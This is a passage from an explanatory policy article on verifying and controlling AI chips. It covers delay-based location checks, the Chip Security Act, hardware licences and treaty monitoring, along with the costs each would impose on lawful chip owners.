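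For a round-trip time *t* and signal speed *v*, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *v* × *t*/2

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and a regulator wants to know whether a chip could be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away. The table uses signal speeds of 208,000 km/s in fibre and 300,000 km/s in a vacuum, the fastest any signal can travel.

| Round trip | Greatest distance through fibre | Absolute limit | Could the chip be in Hong Kong? |
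|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 520 km | 750 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,560 km | 2,250 km | No |
| 40 ms | 4,160 km | 6,000 km | Yes, but it could also be in Singapore |

A fast reply therefore rules out distant places, but a slow one proves little, because the network may be congested or the signal may have taken an indirect route. The time the chip needs to sign the number also makes it look farther away than it is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how measurements from several landmarks can narrow down the location.

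This method is harder to fake than GPS but much less precise, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. It can help show which country a chip is in, but not whether two chips are in the same building or working on the same model. For distributed training, its main use would be to check the chip locations listed in a registry.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5–12.5 million a year. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. The check works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it can't track one in a warehouse. Determined smugglers may also be able to defeat it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead of keys, which an attacker might extract. They report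 up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains the group's comparison of several ways to locate chips. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks, but CSET still recommends them for following up suspicious results. By one estimate, smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, so the problem is probably large.

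### What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act could bring location checks into American law. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, such as delay-based checks or periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, so that owners can't prepare for them.

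On 8 December the House's annual defence bill included the Act, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). But the March version of the Act covers only exports and chips already abroad, so it would not help track chips that stay in the United States, where all five of the largest operating sites are.

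The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's work on its own location software supports Foster's account. Avellar and Grunewald think about a year would be enough to meet the requirements, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two to four years.

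### Could chips enforce the rules themselves?

A hardware licence would let a chip run only while an authority keeps renewing its permission. In one design that Ansari describes, each licence adds to an allowance that the chip uses up as it works, and the chip stops if the allowance runs out. In another design, the chip slows to 1% of its normal speed instead of stopping. Putting 10,000 small security blocks on each chip would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, so chip area isn't the main obstacle.

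Such a system could remotely stop a run at many sites, and would work for all three kinds of run, provided the participants had chips with the new hardware. But it wouldn't affect the millions of accelerators already in use. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to become widespread. If work started at the end of 2026, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

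Another hardware proposal would limit how fast chips can exchange data outside a small group, to stop people from combining many chips into a large cluster. Distributed training weakens this proposal because the limit achieves less when a training method needs to exchange data less often. The limit would still slow down scientific computing and other lawful work.

### Monitoring an international agreement

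Proposals for international agreements borrow heavily from nuclear treaties. Ansari describes plans for an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a system that would let governments jointly pause large training runs. Sharing records would be especially important for a run that crosses borders, because no single government could add up the computing done at all of the run's sites.

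Countries could begin by declaring their large clusters and letting inspectors check these declarations against chip sales, electricity use and satellite images. Operation counters and proofs of what a chip has computed would be more informative, but Ansari points out that the tools most important to a treaty are also the least mature. By the time they are ready, advanced chip production may no longer be concentrated in a few companies, which would make the tools harder to introduce.

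The IAEA's history shows the danger of checking only declared sites. Its early inspections failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, and the agency later began to consider much broader information about each country. An AI agency would likewise have to look for undeclared clusters. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test the methods before a treaty depends on them.

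Ansari thinks a treaty needs equipment that reveals tampering, which is easier to build than tamper-proof equipment. A broken seal could trigger an inspection even if it didn't prove a violation. Joint approval of training runs would go much further, and governments would first have to settle who gets a vote and what happens when one doesn't answer.

### What would monitoring cost lawful users?

Cloud records can reveal when a company is about to train a new model and how large it will be, even if nobody reads its code or data. If providers shared these records with each other, competitors could learn this information, since the largest providers also build AI models. An independent body could collect the totals instead, but its database would be an attractive target for spies. A registry of chip locations would have the same problem.

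Remote controls carry a greater security risk. Anyone who stole the keys to a licensing system might be able to shut down hospitals' AI services as well as training runs, and a government could use the same power against a rival country. Nvidia opposes backdoors, kill switches and spyware in its chips, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill's text may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (disabling chips outside an approved area). A location check only requires the chip to answer a message, so objections to remote shutdown don't automatically apply to it.

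Lawful owners would also have to deal with false alarms. If a regulator checked a million chips a month and 0.1% of the checks gave a false alarm, owners would have to explain 1,000 a month. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that responsible American companies would bear most of the burden while sophisticated smugglers found ways around the system. CSET aims only to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, which location checks can do without catching everyone.

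Lower reporting thresholds would reveal more divided runs, but would also mean identity checks and paperwork for many customers who have done nothing wrong. High thresholds spare universities and small companies most of that burden.
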